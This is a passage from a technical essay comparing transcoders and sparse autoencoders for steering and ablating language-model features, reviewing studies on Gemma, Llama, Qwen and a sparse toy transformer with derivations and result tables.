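Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, put much of the blame on the labels. They labelled features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom elsewhere. They dropped rare tags, required a minimum output score of 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench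 had used one strength for all of them.

On layers 17 and 32 of the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting was still better. A random sample of features with their existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, scored roughly as badly as AxBench had reported, so the gain doesn't come from a more lenient test. Some of it probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because the LoRA figure is for AxBench's original concepts. The concept ratings are more persuasive. On those alone, steering scored nearly as well as prompting, so a correctly labelled feature does mostly bring its concept into the text.

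The two replies disagree about the reason. Arad and colleagues argue that a feature's activations help little in finding good steering features, and that the output score is what identifies them. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference. Features matched to tags only by when they were active still steered better than random ones, even under their old labels. Both findings could hold because both methods discard bad candidates. A feature that reliably tracks the topic of a whole post may be more likely to influence what comes next than one that reacts to a single token such as "primary". Neither team tested this explanation.

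The original verdict therefore partly reflected which features AxBench picked and how it labeled them. An average over features with unreliable labels combines features that have no useful effect with features that have a clear effect on something other than what their labels describe. A comparison between transcoders and sparse autoencoders can easily have the same problem. If researchers label the features of both dictionaries by what activates them, the dictionary whose features happen to promote what they detect will score higher. If they pick the features with the highest output scores from each dictionary, they learn about those features but little about the rest.

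### Success against coherence

Steering with any feature eventually breaks the text if the strength keeps increasing. At a low strength, the "hair" feature has no visible effect. At a medium strength, the model mentions hair in a coherent sentence, and at a high strength it repeats "hair" until it reaches the output limit. With the "primary" feature, the model went from showing no visible effect to repeating "school", with no useful range in between. Having a useful range is part of what makes a feature good for steering.

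AxBench's scoring rewards this middle range. An unreadable answer full of the concept might get 2 for the concept, 0 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, and any zero makes the harmonic mean zero. Ratings of 1 for the concept and 2 for the other two give $3/(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 1.5$. The ratings for fluency and instruction-following act as a crude test of narrowness, because they drop when steering damages abilities unrelated to the concept. But an intervention that made the model get dates wrong, or changed its political opinions, could still receive full marks.

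Because features need different strengths, how the experimenter chooses them can determine the result. If every feature gets the same strength, some will have no detectable effect and others will make the model produce nonsense. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values between 100 and 575 for each feature, using part of their data to choose the best one and the rest to score it. Arad and colleagues chose the strength with the highest ratio of listed tokens to perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. They also excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average. This cap is probably necessary because endless repetition is quite easy to predict, so text like "hair hair hair" could otherwise score well.

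Steering does some damage even at the best strength. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, call it "controlled damage" and think it more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. Their strengths are hundreds of times the value of 1 at which Duan measured stability and collateral, though in a different model, and nobody has shown that features with clean effects at low strengths keep them at high ones. A dictionary will seem narrow if its features barely change the output and effective if they change it a lot. To compare two dictionaries, an experimenter has to measure success and damage over a range of strengths, or adjust the strengths until both dictionaries change the output by the same amount, for instance by matching output KL.

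## Why might a dictionary trained on a component's output have cleaner effects?

A residual-stream SAE learns its directions from the combined output of all the earlier layers, whereas a transcoder learns them from the output of a single MLP. Ameisen and colleagues prefer transcoders for circuit analysis for this reason, since transcoders decompose the model's computations, while SAEs decompose its representations.

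The difference could well matter for side effects. Suppose an attention head writes a vector $a$ and a later MLP writes a vector $b$. Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and they almost always occur together. An SAE can represent the pair with two features, for a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, or with one feature along $a + b$, for a penalty of $\lVert a + b\rVert \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the usual case perfectly, so the single feature gives a lower loss. Steering with that feature then adds both vectors. A transcoder for the later MLP has only $b$ in its target, so its feature writes $b$ alone. This is probably the best reason to expect narrower effects from transcoders. It doesn't apply when one MLP writes both vectors, because a merged transcoder feature then has the lower sparsity penalty too.

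An SAE trained on the MLP's *output* has the same advantage, since it also fits its decoder directions to $m$. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs of this kind in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, using identical architectures and training setups. In all six combinations of block and stream, the transcoders' trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error was similar to the SAEs' or modestly better. This comparison covers reconstruction, not interventions, but it gives no sign that changing the objective alone makes a large difference.

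The encoder's input affects how features divide up the MLP's work. A transcoder feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues show that if such a feature fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, it must also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, because the weighted sums for each pair of problems have the same total. So no transcoder feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku they found features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which promote answers ending in 5. This limit doesn't apply to an SAE that reads the MLP's output, which could have one feature for "ends in 5" if the MLP writes a direction for it. Ablating the "6+9" feature would then affect fewer problems than ablating "ends in 5", but turning up either could have much the same effect.

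### Influence through fixed weights

The case for transcoders also rests on how their features connect. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct influence of one transcoder feature on another splits into a part that depends on the text and a part that doesn't. Take feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ and feature $j$ in a later layer $\ell'$, at the same token position. The activation of $j$ is

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h^{\ell'} + b_j).$$

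Assume that $j$ is active, so the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and set the constant $b_j$ aside. The stream $h^{\ell'}$ is a sum of everything written so far, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. MLP $\ell$ therefore contributes $e_j \cdot m^\ell$. If the transcoder is a good approximation to the MLP, its output can stand in for $m^\ell$:

$$e_j \cdot m^\ell \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot b_d .$$

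The share belonging to feature $i$ is

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the text}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed after training}} .$$

If the fixed product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$ on a text where the activation of $i$ is 3, and 0.5 where it is 1.

SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such constant between them. The influence of one on the other is $z_i\,(\partial z_j / \partial z_i)$, and the derivative changes with the text because it depends on how the MLP's neurons respond. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence. From this, the researcher can't tell whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. With transcoders, the researcher can search the fixed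 products for every earlier feature that would increase the later one's activation.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried explaining features in GPT-2 small without reading the text that activates them. In one case they traced a feature's inputs to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations. The passages that activate it most strongly confirmed the guess. This is an impressive use of the weights, but it only predicts when a feature fires and doesn't show what happens if someone changes it.

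Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring causal effects. On 100 prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should exceed 37, they replaced one MLP with its transcoder and zeroed all but the $k$ features whose activations varied most. For $k$ below 24, the remaining features did better than the same number of MLP neurons. The top features fired on particular ranges of years and promoted the years that follow. The 24th feature raised all the two-digit numbers about equally, and performance fell sharply once they included it. The experiment did not include an SAE, so it supports only a preference for transcoder features over neurons.

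### Where the factorisation breaks

The derivation assumes that $j$ stays active. Suppose feature $i$ contributes 1.5 to the input of $j$ and everything else contributes $-0.5$, so the activation of $j$ is 1. Ablating $i$ lowers the input to $-0.5$, so the activation falls to 0, a drop of 1 rather than the 1.5 given by the formula. An edit can also switch on inactive features, which are missing from a list of influences on active features. Finally, the formula covers only the direct path, but any MLP between the two layers may also respond to the edit.

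Attention adds a factor that depends on the text. If a head in between carries information from position $s$ to position $t$, the influence of $i$ at $s$ on $j$ at $t$ through that head is

$$z_i \; A_{ts}\; (e_j^\top W_{OV}\, d_i),$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix for transforming what it copies and $A_{ts}$ is how strongly $t$ attends to $s$. Since the model computes $A_{ts}$ from the stream, an edit to feature $i$ can change $A_{ts}$ itself. Both Dunefsky and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed to keep the relation linear. The cost is plain in a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for it connects "Sally" features to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model looked back at that word. If a feature for "Aunt" works by directing attention there, a forecast based on frozen attention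 will miss its effect.

Normalisation adds another such factor. Before each attention or MLP part, the model divides the stream by a measure $s$ of its overall size, so the direct influence is really

$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)}{s}.$$

Dunefsky and colleagues estimate $s$ from the activations on each input and treat it as a constant. This is reasonable for small edits, but a large steering vector can increase $s$ considerably. Every other feature's influence on $j$ then shrinks in proportion, even if the feature is unrelated to the concept being steered. Adding enough of any direction has this side effect.

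The fixed products also include many connections that the model never uses. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for pairs that were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this interference, and it does no harm on ordinary text because the two features aren't active together. It may do harm under steering, because adding $d_i$ where feature $i$ would normally be inactive changes the input to every later feature whose encoder overlaps with $d_i$, including ones that are never active with $i$ in ordinary use.

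Any direction $d$ has fixed direct weights to later features, whether it comes from a transcoder, comes from an SAE or is chosen at random. Adding $\alpha d$ to the stream changes the input of a later feature $j$ by $\alpha\,(d \cdot e_j)/s$, if $s$ stays fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn that, with attention frozen, steering experiments are almost bound to confirm the direct connections in their graphs. The indirect effects, which arise when the features changed by the edit act on others, are more informative. Transcoders do have an advantage in tracing these effects, because they describe the route through each MLP in terms of features. Hanna and Ameisen rely on this when they describe the features in a transcoder circuit as guaranteed to be causally relevant under the method's assumptions. Describing the route this way could make an effect easier to predict, but it doesn't make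 the effect itself more uniform across contexts.

### Adding a direction never uses the encoder

Steering that adds $\alpha d_i$ to the original activation doesn't use the encoder. Even when the experimenter instead changes feature activations by a chosen amount, the encoder doesn't affect the added vector. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) sets $z' = z + \alpha v$ and decodes the result, which gives $(D z + b_d) + \alpha D v$. For a given $v$, the encoder affects only $D z + b_d$, the reconstruction without steering.

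In additive steering, a transcoder can therefore differ from an SAE only in which direction the experimenter adds, where in the model, and on which tokens. The location can be the same, because adding a vector to the output of MLP $\ell$ has the same result as adding it to the residual stream entering layer $\ell + 1$. If an SAE on that stream and a transcoder for that MLP learn the same direction, adding it on the same tokens has the same effects regardless of how each dictionary was trained.

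Two tests of interpretability measure how well people or models can tell when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. The results help in forecasting where an ablation will have an effect, but they have no direct bearing on what happens when someone adds the decoder direction. In the first test, Paulo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then judge from the explanation which passages would activate it. On Pythia 160M, with 32 active features, the detection score was 70.2% for SAEs on the MLP's output, 78.7% for transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. The explanations of transcoder features also held up better on weak activations. In Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test, by contrast, a person found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from an SAE on the MLP's *input*. The studies used different models and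 methods, but together they suggest that reading the MLP's input may account for much of the gain in interpretability.

A good encoder and a good decoder direction don't always go together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs trained on artificial data with known features, warns that a decoder direction can match the true one while the encoder fails to fire when the feature is present. Ablating the feature would then do nothing, but adding the direction could work perfectly. The audit also describes a bug in its steering test that was unrelated to the encoder. The test always pushed features in the positive direction, so it measured an effect of exactly zero for one feature that was aligned with the *negative* of its true direction.

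Whatever vector the experimenter adds, it passes through the same later layers that made the effects of SAE features vary from context to context. Hoang and colleagues also cite work in which steering sometimes moved the output opposite to the intended way. The ordinary losses of SAEs and transcoders don't measure what those layers do. (Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs and Kaneko and colleagues' method do train on downstream effects.)

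Training shapes an MLP's weights by their effect on the model's predictions, so the MLP's output has already been selected for usefulness. This alone doesn't favor transcoders over SAEs, because the residual stream consists almost entirely of outputs selected in the same way, and an SAE on the MLP's output learns from exactly the same material. Transcoders would also have to separate that material better, which experiments could test on networks where the directions each component writes are known.

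### A narrow write can be a weak one

The comparison is more complicated for ablation, because the dictionaries remove different amounts. Suppose three successive layers write the same concept along a unit vector $d$, with strengths 2, 1.5 and 1, so that the residual stream contains 4.5 units of $d$ after the third layer. We also assume that every dictionary has learned $d$ perfectly and, for now, that later layers write the same amounts regardless of any changes earlier in the model.

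| Edit | Amount removed | Amount left after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the SAE feature in the stream after layer 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ablate the transcoder feature in layer 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ablate the transcoder feature in layer 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Ablate a CLT feature that writes 2, 1.2 and 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Multiply the layer 1 transcoder feature by −1.25 | 4.5 | 0 |

If the model also has a later unit that responds to the amount of the concept above 2, that unit's activation is 2.5 before any edit. Ablating the SAE feature lowers it to 0, while ablating the layer 1 transcoder feature lowers it only to 0.5. If the model gives the same answer whenever this unit is active at all, the transcoder ablation won't change the answer.

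Suppose also that $d$ overlaps slightly with the encoder of an unrelated feature, so that removing one unit of the concept disturbs that feature by 0.1. The SAE ablation disturbs it by 0.45 and the layer 1 transcoder ablation by 0.2. Both ablations use the same direction and cause the same disturbance per unit removed. The transcoder ablation causes less in total because it removes less of the concept. A researcher who measured only the total disturbance would wrongly conclude that the transcoder was more than twice as narrow.

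Making the transcoder edit larger doesn't quite solve the problem. Multiplying the layer 1 feature by −1.25 subtracts 4.5 units, which brings the total to zero after layer 3, but the stream holds −2.5 units after layer 1 and −1 after layer 2. Layers 2 and 3 would therefore process a negative amount of the concept, which may never occur in ordinary text. An ablation in the stream after layer 3 avoids this.

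The result also depends heavily on the assumption that later layers don't respond. Suppose instead that layers 2 and 3 amplify the concept, with layer 2 writing 0.75 units for every unit already in the stream and layer 3 writing two-sevenths of a unit. If layer 1 writes 2 units, layer 2 adds 1.5 and layer 3 adds 1. Ablating the layer 1 feature now removes all 4.5 units, because the later layers have nothing to amplify. If later layers instead compensate for the loss by writing more, the ablation removes less than 2. The same edit can therefore be weak or strong depending on how the model maintains the concept, and the size of a transcoder feature's own write isn't enough to tell which.

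One likely reason models write a concept repeatedly is that the stream's length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many of them. Each layer reads a normalised version of the stream, so an early write makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. For example, a write of length 2 is a fifth of a stream of length 10 but only a twentieth of one of length 40. The model has to write the information again to keep it legible. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Their CLT collapsed the chain into features in layer 1.

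Ablating one CLT feature can therefore remove more of a concept, though only the part that the feature itself writes. In the table, this leaves 0.7 units, which must come from other features or the reconstruction error. The advantage also depends on the CLT assigning later writes to the right cause. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model to show that a CLT may assign them to the wrong one, because it can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

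A narrow write is useful for testing whether one MLP's contribution matters, because the test should remove only that MLP's 2 units. An SAE on the later stream can't separate those from the other 2.5. To stop the model from using the concept, though, an intervention needs to remove all of it.

### What a skip path leaves in place

A feature in a skip transcoder can write even less, because the direct path $Sh$ supplies part of the MLP's output. If the MLP writes 2 units of a concept and the skip path supplies 0.8 of them, the feature writes only 1.2. Ablating the feature leaves 0.8 units in the MLP's output, in addition to whatever other layers have written.

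The skip path can also change the feature's direction. Suppose the MLP writes $(2, 1)$ when the concept is present and the skip path supplies $(0.8, 1)$. The feature then has to write the remaining $(1.2, 0)$, so steering with it adds nothing along the second coordinate. Leaving out that coordinate makes the direction narrower if the coordinate is a by-product, but incomplete if it is part of the concept.

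The factorisation still holds, with an extra term. An earlier feature $k$ can now influence a later feature $j$ through the skip path of a layer between them. Before normalisation, this influence is $z_k\,(e_j^\top S\, d_k)$, and the part in brackets is again fixed. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' expectation that skip paths won't obstruct circuit tracing, but the skip path has no feature that an experimenter can switch off.

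Paulo and colleagues also point out that adding the identity matrix to $S$ turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", because

$$h + \hat m = D z + (S + I)\,h + b_d$$

approximates the whole stream after the MLP. They see this as bridging the gap between transcoders and residual-stream SAEs. For reconstruction it does, but the features and their decoder directions are the same as before. In the three-layer example, everything that the earlier layers wrote would pass through $(S + I)h$, and ablating a layer 3 feature would still remove at most 1 of the 4.5 units.

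## Do transcoders recover the directions that a network's MLPs write?

A transcoder can only have narrower effects than an SAE if its decoder directions match what the MLP writes. This is hard to check in an ordinary language model, because nearly all of an MLP's neurons are at least slightly active on every token, and nobody knows which combinations of them the model uses as units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small language model whose MLPs write only a few vectors at a time.

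### A network with known directions

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute to the output on any token:

$$m = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}} h)\big) = \sum_{i \in A} a_i v_i .$$

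Here $A$ is the set of eight active neurons and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, a row of $V_{\text{in}}$, that determines when it fires, and a value vector $v_i$, a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, that it adds to the residual stream. By construction, the value vectors are the directions that this MLP writes.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of them from the passages that activate them most, then used the descriptions to judge which other passages would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss (guessing would give 50%). One neuron responds to hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues clamped it to −5 times its activation on a prompt about a hungry boy, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder"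 became more likely.

They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the MLP in the middle layer. The SAE was of the kind that reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, so the two dictionaries differed only in what they read. Each had 8,192 features with eight active, which is exactly enough room for the true set. To score a dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues found the decoder direction closest to each true value vector and averaged the cosines:

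$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j).$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also reconstructed the output better, with a normalised squared error of 0.01 against 0.038. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds in each of five settings. (BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary from token to token while fixing the average.)

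| Setting | Error, transcoder / SAE | Cosine with true value vectors, transcoder / SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 / 0.036 | 0.709 / 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 / 0.068 | 0.661 / 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 / 0.025 | 0.720 / 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.701 / 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 / 0.053 | 0.559 / 0.365 |

These cosines need a baseline, because with 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.24 with it. Subtracting that baseline leaves 0.47 for the transcoder and 0.22 for the SAE, so the transcoder's relative lead is larger than in the raw cosines.

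### What the cosines would mean for an intervention

If an experimenter steers with a decoder direction whose cosine with the true vector is $c$, the edit adds $\sqrt{1-c^2}/c$ units at right angles to the true vector for every unit along it. At the average cosines, this is about 1.0 unit for the transcoder and 1.9 for the SAE, so the SAE edit has an unintended component nearly twice as large for the same amount of the intended vector. This is good support for the idea that transcoders have narrower effects, but it is only an inference from geometry, since Korznikov and colleagues didn't steer or ablate with either dictionary.

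An average score of 0.709 could mean that every value vector has a mediocre match, or that about 62% have a perfect match and the rest do no better than chance. In the second case, a researcher who chose a well-matched feature would see no side effects from errors in its direction. The score also doesn't penalise features that match nothing, because it only looks for a match for each true vector. A researcher who picks a feature from the dictionary may well pick an unmatched one.

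Reading the MLP's input helps so much because the transcoder receives the same input as the neurons and can learn their keys, which avoids the problem of overlapping output vectors. An SAE has to infer from the output alone which eight of 8,192 vectors went into it, and in 256 dimensions these vectors have to overlap. If they pointed in random directions and eight were active at strength 1, an encoder that used the true vectors would typically give some inactive neuron a reading of about 0.68. It would then often miss an active neuron at strength 0.5.

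The transcoder here also has the same form as the MLP it imitates, so a perfect copy was possible. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder keeps its advantage when the forms differ, as they do with 4 or 16 active features. I find this reply only partly convincing, because in all five settings a transcoder feature still fires when one weighted sum of the inputs is large enough, as a neuron in this network does.

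 The MLPs in most current open models multiply two weighted sums together, which no transcoder feature can copy exactly.

Although the transcoder could have copied the MLP exactly, its encoder vectors had an average cosine of only 0.564 with the true keys. It still reproduced the MLP's output with an error of 1%. Matching an MLP's output closely evidently doesn't guarantee recovering the vectors the MLP used to produce it.

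It's unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary models. The network is tiny, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. More importantly, its MLPs write sparse sums of fixed vectors, which is what both dictionaries assume. The result shows that reading an MLP's input makes these vectors easier to find if the MLP writes this way, but not that ordinary MLPs do. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP, with 1,024 neurons, to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Training both dictionaries on this dense copy and looking for the original vectors would be a more realistic test, but they used the copy to study the mixing.

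### Neurons in disguise

Neurons in an ordinary MLP have fixed output vectors, as transcoder features do. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

A neuron in these models has two input vectors, and its activation is

$$a_i = \phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h),$$

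where $\phi$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation is strongly positive when both products are large and positive, so the neuron then responds to the direction $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$. It is strongly negative when the first product is positive and the second negative, so the relevant direction is the difference of the two vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one per sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to one of these directions and its decoder direction is close to the same neuron's output vector. "Close" means a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, such features form a visibly separate cluster.

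The table gives their share of all feature activations in each half of the model, at a threshold of 0.7. It also gives their share of the features in attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a prediction. The graph shares are for each third of the model, at a threshold of 0.6, and include only the ten most influential features per token.

| Transcoder | Activations, first / second half | Graph features, early / middle / late third |
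|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% / 48% | 13% / 25% / 51% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% / 53% | 13% / 24% / 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% / 43% | 13% / 37% / 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% / 55% | 11% / 26% / 77% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% / 52% | 21% / 53% / 41% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% / 55% | 14% / 61% / 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 43% / 35% | 10% / 27% / 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 10% / 25% | 13% / 20% / 38% |

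The main claim, that neuron features make up over half of activations in late layers, holds for seven of the 13 transcoders when averaged over the second half of each model. The lowest average is 14%. Neuron features make up only 4% to 31% of the dictionaries in those layers, but their share of activations is much larger because they fire far more often than other features.

The most useful figures come from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with about 260,000 features, 93% of the MLP's neurons had at least one decoder direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to their output vector, and 86% had one at 0.9 or more. The transcoder therefore found most of the vectors that individual neurons write. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained SAEs on the same MLP's output with similar settings. Neuron features made up 4.4% of the SAE's dictionary and 19% of its activations, against about 5% and 20%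 for the transcoder. The SAE's features needed a cosine of only 0.5 to count, while the transcoder's needed 0.7, so the true gap is wider than these figures suggest. Even so, these results don't show a lead as large as the transcoder's in the Sparse Transformer.

However, a neuron's output vector may not be the best direction to intervene on. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", the layer 22 neurons that fire all respond to a mix of things. One responds to "red" and also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A transcoder feature at the same layer responds mainly to "red". Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. If transcoders only copied neurons, steering with their features would have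 the same mixed effects as steering with those neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that most of the other features correspond to anything in the model. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random initialization and looked for features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, 78% of the shared ones were neuron features. Many of the remaining features had barely moved from their initial directions. If a feature's direction depends on the random initialization, its side effects probably do too.

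But this pattern is weaker in transcoders that use JumpReLU. In one with about 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared when it was trained with another seed, but only 13,000 of all its features were neuron features. At least 54,000 of the stable features were therefore not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are a substantial exception to the claim that only neuron features are stable.

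### How the output responds to the input

Their other evidence comes from Jacobians. The Jacobian of an MLP is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, so a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by about $J\delta$. It determines how an edit made earlier in the model passes through the MLP. For the MLP and for a transcoder, the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i w_{\text{down},i}\,(\nabla a_i)^\top, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^\top ,$$

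where $w_{\text{down},i}$ is the output vector of neuron $i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the two matrices by treating each as one long vector and taking the cosine. For a single feature and a single neuron, this cosine is the product of the cosine between their output vectors and the cosine between their input directions. A feature that matches a neuron at 0.7 on both sides therefore matches its part of the Jacobian at only 0.49.

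At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Keeping only the neuron features gave the same figure, while keeping only the non-neuron features gave about 0.05. The pattern was similar across six transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models. The non-neuron features stayed near 0.1 at every depth except the last few layers. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active features, gave a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

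Features that resemble neurons are bound to match the MLP's Jacobian better, because the Jacobian is a sum over neurons. The low score of the other features is more informative, because a feature that correctly combined several neurons would also match. On this evidence, most non-neuron features help reproduce the MLP's output but don't respond to changes in the input as the MLP does. This is a reason to distrust predictions made by tracing an edit through a transcoder, though adding a Jacobian term to the training loss might help. The evidence is less relevant to steering with a decoder direction, which doesn't require the transcoder to compute anything.

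### Removing the features that add numbers

Shabalin and Piotrowski report one ablation of transcoder features. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a small subspace of the residual stream. Of the 131,072 features in a transcoder, 87 wrote partly into the same subspace, meaning that the projection of each feature's decoder direction onto it was at least 0.4 times the direction's full length. Of these 87 directions, 63 were close to one of the neurons' output vectors, and 24 were less well aligned.

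| Contribution removed from the MLP's output | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 63 well-aligned features, subtracted twice | 43.7% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features does almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder found directions the model depends on. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that removing only the 63 aligned features leaves accuracy at 75.2%, and that removing the 24 less aligned features as well lowers it to 30.6%. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that the 24 are artefacts of training, which they draw because removing the 24 alone has no effect. The effect of removing a feature here depends heavily on which others are still present, perhaps because the 24 act as a partial backup that matters only once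 the 63 are gone.

This experiment measured only accuracy at addition, so we can judge from it how strong the effect was but not how narrow. It also had no SAE for comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski did check for side effects in a separate test on neurons. They selected 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B that seemed related to apology and distress, and multiplied their output vectors by −4. When users repeatedly rejected the model's answers to impossible puzzles, the share of conversations in which its reply sounded markedly distressed fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed the same to three decimal places. Narrow interventions may therefore be possible without any learned dictionary, though these benchmarks are only a coarse test of narrowness.

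### Scores for knowing when a feature fires

Paulo, Shabalin and colleagues make a more favourable case for transcoders, based on interpretability. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each feature from forty short passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activations. They then tested whether the same model could use the explanation to predict when the feature fires. In detection, it judged which new passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judged whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones on which the feature fires. In simulation, it predicted how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score reflects how well the predictions track the real activations.

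| Model | Detection, SAE / skip transcoder | Fuzzing, SAE / skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE / skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% / 80.9% | 74.6% / 86.4% | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% / 83.8% | 78.4% / 89.5% | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% / 79.4% | 77.2% / 85.7% | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% / 79.6% | 80.5% / 84.6% | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The skip transcoder beats the MLP-output SAE in every comparison, although its lead in detection shrinks from about 11 points in the Pythia models to 4 in Gemma.

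Like detection, the other two tests don't use the decoder. If someone replaced every decoder direction in a trained transcoder with a random vector, each feature would keep the same scores, but steering with it would have arbitrary effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that their features might be useful for steering, but they didn't test this.

A neuron feature can be easier to interpret than the neuron it copies, but if its decoder direction matches the neuron's output vector, adding either one has the same effect. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron. In another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse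 when they came from the whole range of activations. A transcoder feature can thus be easier to explain because it doesn't fire where its neuron is weakly active.

### Interpretability against steering in 90 SAEs

In practice, dictionaries with more interpretable features might still tend to be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 residual-stream SAEs across three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a detection test much like the one above, and steering with AxBench's ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency.

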